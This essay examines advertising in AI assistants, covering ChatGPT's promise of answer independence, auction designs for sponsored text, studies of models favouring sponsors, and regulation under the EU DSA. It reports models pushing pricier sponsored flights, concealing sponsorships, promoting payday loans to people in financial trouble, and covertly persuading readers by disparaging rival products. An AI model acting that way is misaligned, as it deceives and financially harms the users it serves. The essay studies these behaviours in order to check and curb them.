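OpenAI's central promise is answer independence, the claim that advertising does not influence the text of ChatGPT's answers. In terms of reward, we can treat buying ads as a feature of a brand and count the extra mentions it brings. If a shoemaker appears in 40 of 100 answers before it buys ads and in 60 afterwards, with everything else equal, advertising has brought it 20 extra mentions. Answer independence means that this number is zero. Qiu and Mei similarly define commercial influence as the chance that the assistant recommends a product with a commercial intervention minus the chance without it.

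The argument for believing the promise goes roughly like this:

1. Advertisers buy a space below the answer, and no words inside it.
2. The systems that choose ads are separate from the system that writes answers, so a payment cannot reach the text.
3. OpenAI optimizes answers for what helps the user, because losing users' trust would cost it more than advertising brings in.
4. Ads have labels and sit apart from the answer, so users do not mistake them for advice.
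5. Users can therefore trust a recommendation in ChatGPT as much as they could if it had no ads.

Outside evidence supports the claim about where ads appear. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit by Emma Lurie and colleagues, published in August 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, and most promoted a company rather than a particular product.

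The claim that the systems are separate rests on OpenAI's own account. In May, its head of ads, Asad Awan, told reporters that paid placements do not affect how the core model works, according to Quartz (2026). This is plausible because, as described, information flows from the conversation to the ad system but not back. Ads could still affect later answers indirectly if they increase a shoe's sales, the shoe collects more reviews as a result, and ChatGPT then reads those reviews. Television advertising has the same effect, so it would be harsh to call this a broken promise.

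#### Pressure on the whole product

Even when an assistant's answers and ads come from separate systems, the same company's managers oversee both. They decide how long answers are, how often the assistant suggests shopping and which version of a model to release, and all of these decisions can affect advertising income. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust answers to put accuracy before profit if a company trained its model to earn advertising revenue. *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026), from the University of Sydney, asks whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising becomes central to the business.

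The strict test of answer independence would miss this kind of pressure. Suppose ChatGPT started telling runners to replace their shoes every 300 miles instead of every 500. All shoemakers would benefit, and paying for ads would still get a brand no extra mentions. But more runners would be ready to buy, so clicks on the ads below the answer would rise. Qiu and Mei distinguish product mentions from framing like this, steering what users do next, and shaping their long-term preferences. They argue that mentions are the easiest to detect and that the others may matter more for users' autonomy.

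If a team at OpenAI chose between two model versions partly by total revenue, it could select for a tendency to bring up shopping without noticing. Nobody would need to intend this, just as nobody intended the goblins.

OpenAI replies that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Advertising also brings in only about a dollar per user per year, which is hardly worth endangering its income from subscriptions and businesses. This is a good reply for 2026, but it weakens as advertising grows. The company is already moving ads closer to the conversation. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad chat with a business-funded agent. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

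#### Confusion about what is an ad

Users can mistake unpaid content for advertising. In December 2025, before ChatGPT had any ads, a paying subscriber asked about Windows disk encryption and was furious to get a link to shop at Target. Gizmodo explains that the link looked like an ad but wasn't one, and that Target had recently announced a feature connecting ChatGPT to its store. Labeling real ads truthfully only partly helps if people can't tell why a shop's name appears.

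A user may also mistake a sponsored product for the assistant's own advice, which is more worrying than the reverse. Labeling ads and keeping them below the answer makes this less likely than weaving them into the text, where experiments have found that people often miss them. Sponsored Agents are a harder case because the user clicks an ad and then talks, inside ChatGPT, to an agent that works much like ChatGPT but is paid for by a seller. The user may easily forget a label at the top of that chat ten messages later.

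#### No outside check

OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Those measures reflect what users believe, and users would still believe the answers were independent if advertising influenced the answers too subtly for them to notice.

Outsiders can test part of the promise. Free users can turn ads off, so an auditor could ask the same questions from matched accounts with and without ads and compare how often each brand appears. That would detect an effect that occurs only when ads are on. To detect an effect on all users, the auditor could track how often the assistant mentions brands before and after they first advertise, and compare the change with their mentions in an assistant that carries no ads. Neither test would reveal a general bias toward shopping. Detecting that would require access to how OpenAI trains and selects its models.

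#### Ads as the price of free access

OpenAI's broadest reply is that ads fund access for people who can't pay. Answering more than a billion people a week is expensive, and without ads the company would probably have to cut free use or raise prices. Most consumers in a Forrester survey panel would tolerate ads in exchange for free access, although they disliked any blurring of information and promotion.

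An ad-funded assistant could benefit users greatly even if its answers were slightly biased. A runner who would buy a shoe worth 6 without an assistant still gains 2 if a paid recommendation leads them to shoe B, worth 8. This argument supports having ads, but it gives no reason to believe that they don't affect the answers. If anything, a company that depends on ads to keep its service free has more reason to increase its revenue from them.

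The people this bargain is supposed to help may also see more ads. In the audit by Lurie and colleagues, the odds of receiving an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of household income associated with an account. At that rate, an extra $50,000 of income lowers the odds by about 64%. The researchers could not explain the pattern, and it does not show that OpenAI targets poorer users. Race had no statistically significant effect, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

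ChatGPT's ads are placed apart from its answers and run on separate systems, so a brand probably cannot currently pay to appear in the answers. OpenAI's promise to shape the whole product for the user's benefit is much harder to verify, and growing advertising income would strain that promise most.

### Auctions inside the answer

Researchers have also designed systems that would sell influence over the text itself. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product that does this, but their survey describes several proposals, which differ mainly in what advertisers bid for.

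In a design by Dütting and colleagues, advertisers bid for influence over each token of the answer. Each advertiser has a language model that gives its preferred probabilities for the next token, and the system blends these according to the bids. Suppose an assistant has written "The best way to get to Edinburgh is by" and must choose between "plane" and "train". An airline's model gives "plane" 90%, and a railway's model gives it 10%. If the airline bids $3 and the railway $1, the airline's model gets three quarters of the weight, and the chance of "plane" is 70% (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%). If they swap bids, the chance falls to 30%.

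Hajiaghayi and colleagues propose selling ads in larger segments of an answer, such as paragraphs. For each segment, their system retrieves an ad with a probability that depends on its bid and relevance, and the model works the ad into the text. An answer about a weekend in Edinburgh could include one advertiser in the paragraph on hotels and another in the paragraph on restaurants. Dubey and colleagues instead propose auctioning prominence within a summary of several advertisers, so a hotel that bids more might get 60 words instead of 30.

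In another approach, by Soumalias and colleagues, advertisers compete over complete replies. The system drafts several answers and chooses among them based partly on how much each advertiser values each one. The rules give advertisers an incentive to report these values truthfully, but users may still not know that an auction took place.

All these designs give up answer independence, but some would be easier to check. When advertisers' models jointly choose every token, no version of the answer exists without their influence, so nobody can identify the words they changed. Other systems write an ordinary answer first and insert the ads afterwards. An operator could keep that first draft and show it to an auditor or the user, who could compare it with the final answer to see what the advertiser changed.

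## Assistants instructed to favour a sponsor

An operator can sell influence over answers without an auction by adding a sentence to the system prompt that asks the assistant to favor certain companies. The profit depends on whether the model follows the instruction and whether people then take its advice. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps separately.

### Two flights, one of them sponsored

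*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt named a few airlines that paid the site a commission. It suggested giving their flights priority but left the decision to the model. In the version that Maier and colleagues later repeated, a traveler needed to get to Mumbai and the model saw two flights with comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The sponsors changed at random from trial to trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline can't explain the results.

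Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time when the user's message suggested a privileged background and 49% when it suggested a disadvantaged one. To find out what drove this, Wu and colleagues stated the user's wealth and the site's commission in the prompt and fitted a logit model:

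P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c_n − c_s)/w + γ × r × c_s)

Here c_s and c_n are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight, w is the user's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ converts the total into a probability. α is the model's general lean toward sponsors, while β and γ weight the user's loss and the operator's commission. An extra $700 is 7% of a wealth of $10,000 but only 0.35% of $200,000, so the second term matters less for richer users.

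Most models responded to the user's wealth, but few responded consistently to the commission. Maier and colleagues got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed its recommendations, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 made it recommend the sponsored flight about 80 percentage points more often. The model does not seem to have considered how much the operator would earn. Mentioning a sponsor was enough to make it favour the sponsored flight, unless the price would clearly hurt the user.

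Even when users had only enough money for the cheaper flight, the models recommended the sponsored one in 21% of trials on average.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten open models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. All were given a soft suggestion in the system prompt to favour the sponsor. After the researchers corrected several of their measurement errors, the open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models did so in 53%.

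### What the models didn't mention

In another test by Wu and colleagues, the user asked the assistant to book a flight on a specific airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. None of the models gave false facts about either flight. But when they mentioned the sponsored flight, Grok described it more favorably than the user's choice in about 95% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did.

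The models did worse on disclosure, leaving out the sponsorship an average of 65% of the time when they brought up the sponsored flight. Claude left it out about 98% of the time, although it was among the models least likely to push sponsors. *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a response to the study on the travel blog View from the Wing, points out that users hadn't asked about sponsorship. That is a weak defense, because a user who doesn't suspect a sponsor has no reason to ask. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC has treated a ranking as deceptive when it looked objective but depended on undisclosed payments.

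The exact rates of concealment are uncertain, however. Maier and colleagues' three judge models put the share of replies that hid a sponsorship at 5%, 33% and 34%.

### Payday loans

The most troubling results involve payday lenders, which offer short-term, high-cost loans. Wu and colleagues described a user in serious financial trouble and instructed the model, in the system prompt, to promote the lenders when "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them in at most 1% of trials, while every other model did so in at least 60%. GPT-5.1 recommended the lenders even though it never advertised a study service to users whose math problem it had just solved.

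When Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in 200 of 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted promotions by searching the replies for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against these loans would also count as a promotion. They read 30 replies and estimated the overcount at below 2%, but a sample of 30 is too small to rule out an error rate of 10%, which would still leave the true rate at around 90%.

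View from the Wing argues that the study shows only that models follow instructions, which is what we want from them. This is a reasonable point about the flights. A shop can ask its staff to show customers the house brand, and an assistant that ignored its operator would be of little use to any business. The blog also objects that the study treats the cheapest flight as the best one, when some travelers would pay more for Emirates than for British Airways. But such preferences can't explain the average result, since the researchers chose the sponsors at random.

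The argument fails for the payday loans because the instruction applied only when a loan would benefit the user, and an expensive loan rarely benefits someone already in financial trouble. Claude's refusals also show that a model can accept a sponsorship instruction in general without applying it to a harmful product.

### Whom the assistant works for

The flight prompt told the model both that it worked for the booking site and that the site had sponsors. The role alone may have some effect. Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents usually avoid products with a "Sponsored" tag. In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), Wadi and Ma varied the party that a shopping agent works for. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, the study found that agents avoid sponsored products less when the system prompt says they work for a booking platform. An operator could therefore help its advertisers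 just by telling the assistant that it works for the operator, without asking it to promote anything.

Users can reduce sponsored recommendations, but not eliminate them, by asking the assistant to change roles. When users in Maier and colleagues' experiment asked it to drop the booking-site role and act as their independent travel adviser, the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 20.1%, but some models recommended sponsored options almost as often as before.

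Instructions from the operator to protect the customer are also unreliable. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini nearly always became more likely to recommend it, often doing so more than 90% of the time. An operator that adds "put the customer first" to its system prompt should check that the instruction has the intended effect.

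### Steering with a question

An assistant can also favour a sponsor before it recommends anything by choosing which question to ask. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, and simulated shoppers. One model asked the shopper a question, and a separate model, which had no information about the sponsor, recommended a product based on the answer.

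In one of the examples, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life, but the sponsored pair is more comfortable and the other is better on a third feature. If the assistant asks "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?", a shopper who cares most about the third feature may honestly answer "comfort" and get the sponsored pair. The shopper ends up with the worse product without making a mistake, as in Banchio and colleagues' model of a platform that asks questions.

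No recommendation changed when the prompt said that the platform would benefit from one product but that the questioner should remain helpful. Sponsored recommendations rose from 40% to 70% when the prompt instructed the questioner to ask about the sponsor's strength and avoid the rival's. The shopper got a worse product in 12 of the 40 cases and a better one in none.

The mild instruction had no effect, whereas a mild suggestion in the flight experiment worked about half the time. Newer models may be better at resisting such suggestions. But the prompt also reminded the model to be helpful, and a model that controls only the question has less room to favor anyone. With 40 simulated cases, all built from one template, the test can't separate these explanations.

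### What users can do

Maier and colleagues tested four short additions to the user's request for a flight. The table shows how often the models then recommended the sponsored flight.

| Addition to the request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
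| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

A one-sentence request from the user for a table worked best. With GPT-4o, it cut the rate from 45% to zero, while rewriting the operator's system prompt to tell the model to serve only the customer cut it to 26%.

The table may not explain all of the improvement, because the same sentence included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which worked nearly as well alone. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a user asks for a table but also cares about legroom or the airline's safety record. The model was also given both flights, whereas a runner who asks for a table of shoes sees only the shoes the assistant has chosen to list, and a sponsor could influence that list too.

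Maier and colleagues see teaching people to ask for comparisons as the most promising remedy they measured. They add that neither this nor price-comparison sites would do much to help people considering payday loans, who are in no position to shop around.

### Choosing an ebook

The best evidence on whether people follow a sponsored recommendation comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 real titles, averaging $7.40 in price, and told them they would receive it after the study. A randomly selected fifth of the books they saw were sponsored, so readers unaffected by sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

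Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five models, which showed books in a swipeable row. One version of the chat put the sponsored book first but described it neutrally. In the other three, the model's prompt included instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, and the versions differed in how open the persuasion was.

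The last column gives the average detection score. A participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the study promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
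| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with persuasion the model had to hide | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chat did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the model was told to persuade them. Only 22% of the people in the persuasion group noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the model had pushed.

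Hiding the persuasion reduced its effect. Open persuasion added 41 percentage points to the 20% expected by chance, while hidden persuasion added 21. Hiding the persuasion also cut detection by almost half, so an operator worried about complaints might accept the smaller effect.

The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded. One of them was Claude Opus 4.5, which had usually not followed the suggestion to favor sponsored flights. Models may be more likely to follow a direct order than a suggestion. The conflict was also less obvious, since nothing marked the sponsored book as worse or more expensive than the others.

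### Why wording mattered more than placement

In the examination model, placement mainly affects whether people look at an item. With only a few books on the screen, people can easily look at all of them, so coming first adds little. Wording affects the chance that a book attracts someone who looks at it, and that chance can rise much more.

If a reader chooses among five books in proportion to their appeal, the sponsored book needs about 1.5 times the appeal of each rival to be chosen 26.8% of the time, and about 6.3 times to be chosen 61.2% of the time.

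The models created this gap partly by making the other books sound worse. They attached caveats to the rivals or described them flatly, while they praised nearly every sponsored book warmly and linked it to what the reader had said. A model might call the sponsored thriller "impossible to put down" and mention that a rival "takes a while to get going". Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. The models rarely invented claims about the books.

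Caveats about rivals were the strongest predictor that a reader would choose a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of rivals and then personal appeals. Lavish praise didn't predict readers' choices, perhaps because almost every sponsored book received it. The models chose these tactics during each conversation, so the experiment can't prove that the caveats caused the choices. Some readers may have prompted the models to give more caveats and also been easier to persuade.

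This makes the answers hard to check. An auditor can look for false claims about the sponsored book, but a slightly dull description of its rival is still true, and looks suspicious only when compared with the description the model would have written without a sponsor.

Placement may matter more for other purchases. In this experiment it had little effect even on the search page, although the experiments with Google, Bing and Expedia found strong effects of rank. People choosing a novel for themselves may look further down a list than people checking a fact.

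### Labels and warnings

Salvi and colleagues expected the labels and the warning to protect readers. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows for anything from no protection to a fall of about 12 points, and even a 12-point fall would leave sponsored books far more popular than under neutral descriptions. This comparison is slightly weaker than the others in the study, because the researchers recruited the group that didn't see labels in January 2026 and the group that did in February.

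Readers can learn from a label that somebody paid to promote a book, but not that the caveat about the next book is part of the promotion. Labelling didn't change the model's tactics, except that the model sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Readers may also have seen the labels without thinking of them as bias, which would help explain why detection reached only 35%.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) studied personalized ads that a chatbot works into its answers. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, it found that users often fail to recognize these ads even when the answer discloses them.

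*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 258 conversations and inserted the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with and without a "Sponsored" label. People compared the versions in pairs and tended to prefer those in which the ad was harder to notice. Labeling the ad shifted their preference toward the end of the answer, which supports OpenAI's placement of ads in ChatGPT. Advertisers want people to notice their ads, so they have a reason to push for ads that users like less.

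### How much of this applies to real assistants

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers told the models to favour sponsors, while OpenAI says that its ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, the results are weak evidence about the ads ChatGPT shows now. The version of the ebook chat with neutral descriptions is closer to those ads, and its result of 26.8% is not much above chance.

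The results apply better to assistants whose operators sell something, such as a booking site, a bookshop or a lender. OpenAI's business-funded Sponsored Agents are also closer to the persuasion experiment than ordinary ads are. Nobody has shown how many operators give such instructions, but the experiments show that one sentence would be enough to make an assistant favour a sponsor, and that most customers wouldn't notice.

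The stakes in the ebook experiment were small because the book was free to participants. Someone spending $900 on a laptop would probably read some reviews first. On the other hand, Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, and a real advertiser that matched its books to readers' tastes might do better. *The Illusion of Choice* tested decisions that had a right answer. People using an assistant with manipulated instructions and sources made the right decision up to 50 percentage points less often.

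Another defense is that the readers didn't seem to regret their choices. After choosing, they could swap the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, so people whom a model had persuaded valued their books about as much as anyone else. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, most people in the persuasion groups who had kept their book still did. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in those groups and 1 point in the search group.

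Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction, which seems too strong to me, because about two thirds of the participants preferred a dollar to a book that sold for several times as much. In every group, most participants didn't care much about their book, which also makes them easier to persuade. The swap would also miss a moderate loss, because a reader who ended up with a book they valued at $2 instead of one they valued at $4 would still keep it rather than take the dollar. The experiment found no sign that persuasion left readers worse off, but it could easily have missed such harm.

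Finally, most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and companies have released several generations since. Better models do not necessarily treat users better. In the flight experiment, larger Claude and Gemini models treated users better than smaller ones, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models treated them worse. A newer model can also favor sponsors without being told to. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, at a low reasoning setting, made the best available purchase every time in an online shop without sponsored slots. When the shop put the products it wanted to sell into labeled slots near the top of the results, the rate fell to 63.3%.

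## What a good default would be and how it could be enforced

Even an assistant without ads or sponsors has to suggest something when a request leaves the choice open, so improving defaults requires a standard for judging them. Two example requests help compare possible standards. In one, someone asks for a quick dinner idea and says nothing else. In the other, someone is $400 short until payday and asks where to borrow it.

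### Standards for a dinner and a loan

The assistant could suggest what the user would choose if they knew the relevant facts. This leaves the authority with the user, and researchers can test it by giving some people a full comparison and checking whether the default matches what they pick. Choosing a loan is an easy case. Suppose a payday lender charges $15 per $100 for two weeks (an invented example). Someone who borrows $400 and renews the loan four times pays $300 in fees and still owes the $400. A credit union's six-month loan for the same amount at 28% a year costs about $33 in interest. Few people who saw those figures and qualified for both loans would choose the payday lender.

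With dinner, the result depends on which facts are relevant. Most people who know the price and cooking time of a chicken dish may be happy with it, but some would change their minds after seeing how the chicken lived. The standard doesn't determine whether they need to know that. It also assumes that people have a preference before they hear the recommendation, whereas in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of the judge, the recommendation changes what the person wants.

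Loyalty is a stricter standard. A lawyer who owes it to a client has to put the client's interests first and can't secretly profit from the advice. A loyal assistant would take no commission from lenders, would ask what the money is for, and might suggest asking the landlord for another week. Nearly every model in the payday-loan experiment would fail this test. When a user asks for a dinner recipe, loyalty means checking for allergies and not promoting a sauce whose maker pays the operator, but thousands of recipes would still qualify.

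An assistant's duty of loyalty to its users could depend on how it presents itself. A general assistant that invites people to discuss their debts and health is presenting itself as an adviser, and people will trust it as one. Full loyalty is too much to ask of a retailer's chatbot, because customers don't expect a shop's staff to recommend the shop next door.

Equal treatment of suppliers means that equally good offers get equal exposure. The user loses nothing by this, while a supplier that an assistant never names can lose most of its sales. For dinner, the assistant would rotate among good recipe sites and say "soy sauce" without naming a brand. The loan example shows why the offers have to be equally good. If 15 of 20 lenders are payday lenders, giving every lender the same exposure would send 75% of recommendations to the worst option. Equal treatment therefore works best as a tie-breaker,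 after some other standard has defined "good".

Variety protects users when the assistant guesses wrong about what they want. A lentil curry, an omelet and a chicken stir-fry will suit more people than three chicken dishes. Someone short of money could benefit from seeing a payment plan, an advance from their employer and a credit union loan, but adding a payday loan for the sake of variety would be foolish. Variety helps the user only if it appears within each answer. An assistant that suggests a single dish to each person, but varies the dish from person to person, spreads attention among recipe writers without offering anyone a choice.

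### Moral caution

These standards cover only users and suppliers. A proposal from within the effective altruism movement would also have assistants consider animals and the environment. Assistants would stop defaulting to animal products and high-emission travel, but both would remain available to anyone who wants them.

The evidence about current defaults is anecdotal. In an informal test, five assistants were each asked once for a quick dinner. Four suggested shrimp, salmon or chicken, and two of them then offered a vegetarian version. Gemini listed several dishes, some of which could be meatless. When asked to plan a two-week vacation from New York for under $3,000, Gemini asked for more information, and the other four picked Mexico or Portugal, which usually means flying.

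The case for changing the defaults starts from the claim that no default is neutral. Current defaults favor convenience, existing habits and the companies' profits. According to several serious moral views, intensive animal farming causes enormous suffering. If one of those views may be right, and a different suggestion would be only a small burden on the user, the cautious choice is for the assistant to suggest the less harmful option, explain why, and make it easy to refuse.

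The proposal would draw on the views of ethicists. If at least half of the relevant experts agree, it counts their position as a "prevailing view", which an assistant would present with hedging. If three quarters agree, it counts the position as a consensus, which the assistant could state confidently. In a survey by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, about 60% of ethicists rated eating meat as more bad than good. An assistant could also match such figures by favoring plant-based dishes in about 60% of its answers.

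A rough calculation suggests that a plant-based default in ChatGPT could spare about 9 million animals a year. It assumes that 5 million people a day ask for a recipe, that a plant-based dish could satisfy half of the requests, that 30% of those meals change as a result, and that 30 changed meals spare one animal. Nobody has measured the 30%. If only 3% of the meals changed, the total would be about 900,000. The estimate of 30 meals per animal is also very rough, because a plate of shrimp takes many animals and a steak takes a small part of one.

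Moral caution and loyalty to the user lead to the same behavior in the payday loan case. But an assistant that refused to discuss borrowing at all would protect only its operator, since the user might then go to an illegal lender.

One objection to a plant-based default is that a company would be using its position to promote a contested moral view. This is more accurate than the usual charge of paternalism, a label the proposal's supporters accept, because paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, while this default mainly protects animals.

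Supporters reply that existing defaults promote values too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks salmon is neutral, but it doesn't show that lentils are better, just as the cafeteria argument doesn't show which food should come first. Salmon and chicken also have the advantage of resembling what most users would have picked anyway. The underlying disagreement is about whether harm to others should count in advice that users request for themselves.

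The weakest part of the proposal is its reliance on ethicists. People who welcome following the majority of ethicists on meat might object to doing so on euthanasia, but companies that fix the rule in advance would have to follow the majority on both. The proposal itself warns that authoritarian governments could use defaults to silence dissent, and that users might leave for a less demanding assistant.

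A milder version is easier to defend. ChatGPT suggested shrimp and then asked if the user wanted a vegetarian version. It could instead suggest a lentil dish and then offer one with shrimp. The user would have the same two options and could get the shrimp dish by typing only a few words.

### Attention as a moral skill

Even a good suggestion can have a downside if it stops people from thinking about the question. Some philosophers regard paying attention well as a moral skill that people develop through practice. They judge attention by what a person attends to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. For example, a good friend notices that someone is depressed, and does so out of care for them.

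On this account, recommender systems can do harm by drawing attention to the wrong things, as Twitter's algorithm did when it selected angrier tweets. But a system that always picked the right things could also weaken people's skill at choosing what to attend to, just as drivers who rely on a navigation app get lost when the battery dies.

This argument counts against a silent plant-based default as well as a silent salmon one. Someone who cooks lentils only because an assistant suggested them may spare an animal without thinking about animals. The assistant would bring the issue to their attention by giving its reason in a sentence or asking whether they eat meat. In the loan case, a person worried about Friday's rent may think only about who will lend by Friday. Asking what the money is for could remind them that the landlord might wait.

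There is little evidence that such deskilling happens with assistants. The philosopher Shannon Vallor cites research in which heavy media multitaskers were more easily distracted, but people who are easily distracted may be more likely to multitask in the first place. Delegation also frees attention, so a parent who spends less time choosing dinner may have more time to notice that a child is upset. The deskilling argument therefore supports mentioning what is at stake in a serious choice, but not making people deliberate over every meal.

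### What each remedy can reach

A default can go wrong because a seller paid to influence it, an operator gave an instruction, or the assistant learned a bad habit in training. Users may also stay with a poor assistant because they never try another. Each remedy addresses only some of these causes.

Sponsorship labels apply only to suggestions that someone paid for. As far as anyone knows, nobody paid for the shrimp suggestion, so it would not get a label. Labels also did little to protect readers in the ebook experiment. A borrower would probably learn more from seeing the $300 in fees than from the word "Sponsored".

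Separating ads from answers, as OpenAI says it does in ChatGPT, stops sellers from paying to influence the answers. It can't correct a tendency the model learned in training, and it doesn't help with a lender's own chatbot, where the whole answer is a kind of advertisement.

User settings replace the default with a stated preference. Someone who saves "vegetarian" or "never suggest high-cost loans" has decided that part of the choice, whatever standard the company prefers. Settings suit questions on which people disagree morally, but most users would probably leave them alone, as they do with their search engine. A button shown when the user asks a question might work better. It could add to the prompt the request for a neutral table that nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations in the flight experiment.

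Companies could also publish recommendation profiles of what an assistant actually recommends for a fixed set of questions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes only intended behavior. A profile might look like this, with invented figures for what two versions of a model recommend first.

| First recommendation | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner with meat or fish | 81% | 64% |
| Dinner without meat or fish | 19% | 36% |
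| Payday loan | 2% | 9% |
| Another kind of loan | 48% | 51% |
| A way to avoid borrowing | 50% | 40% |

A journalist reading the profile could see that payday loans had risen from 2% to 9%, which no individual borrower could notice, and ask the company why. Profiles therefore reveal habits a model learned in training, which labels and separation miss. A company might train its model to do well on the published questions, so an outsider should keep some questions secret. A profile of ChatGPT also wouldn't cover a bookshop's chatbot that uses the same model with its own system prompt.

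Outside audits can detect hidden instructions and habits if they affect an assistant's answers. But an auditor needs a standard to pass or fail an assistant. For loans, the rule could be that an assistant never recommends a payday loan to someone who has described a cheaper option. For dinner, an auditor can report the 81% figure and let others debate it.

Competition rules help users leave a bad assistant and help rivals build a better one. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, lets some chatbots with search functions qualify for access to Google's search data. But switching helps only if the assistants differ. Four of the five assistants in the dinner test suggested seafood or chicken, and all three engines in the Italian study favored popular brands.

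### What changed in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which makes it subject to these duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

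The law requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, and an independent auditor must check its compliance at least once a year, but the law doesn't define a good default. The European Commission's announcement mentions illegal content and risks to minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The Commission's guide to these duties, *DSA*, includes consumer protection and media pluralism among fundamental rights. Steering people in debt toward payday loans could therefore count as a risk that OpenAI has to address. The guide doesn't mention animals, so the shrimp recipe would probably raise no issue.

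It is less clear which answers the stricter rules cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT's search function, but ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says its own new powers extend, where applicable, to "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as such a system. If the Commission disagrees, the stricter rules might cover a dinner suggestion that came from a web search but not the same suggestion made without one.

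Very large services must also offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. In an assistant, this makes the default matter more, because the assistant has less information about the user to adapt to.

The new advertising records could be more useful. Article 39 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, requires a public, searchable database of ads. For each ad, it must include the content, the advertiser, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. Entries must stay available for a year after the ad last ran.

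Auditors could use the dates when companies first advertised to test whether ads influence answers. Suppose ChatGPT names a shoemaker in 30 of 100 answers before its first ad and in 38 afterwards, while similar shoemakers that never advertised go from 30 to 35. Five of the eight extra mentions would probably have happened anyway, and advertising might explain the other three. Auditors would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new shoe released the same month.

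Article 39 doesn't require the database to include the conversations in which ads appear, so it doesn't have to show that a lender's ad ran below a message about unpaid rent. Regulators may also have to enforce the rules before the records are usable. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, TikTok committed to showing complete ads with their links, updating its database within 24 hours and publishing the targeting criteria that advertisers select.

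The European Commission's guidance (2025) describes two ways for researchers to obtain data. Those who meet certain conditions can collect data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. Vetted researchers can also apply for non-public data through the national regulator, which for ChatGPT is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The second way matters more for assistants, because most of their answers appear only in private conversations. Non-public data might show how often assistants give a payday lender's name to real borrowers, and not just to the ones an auditor invents.

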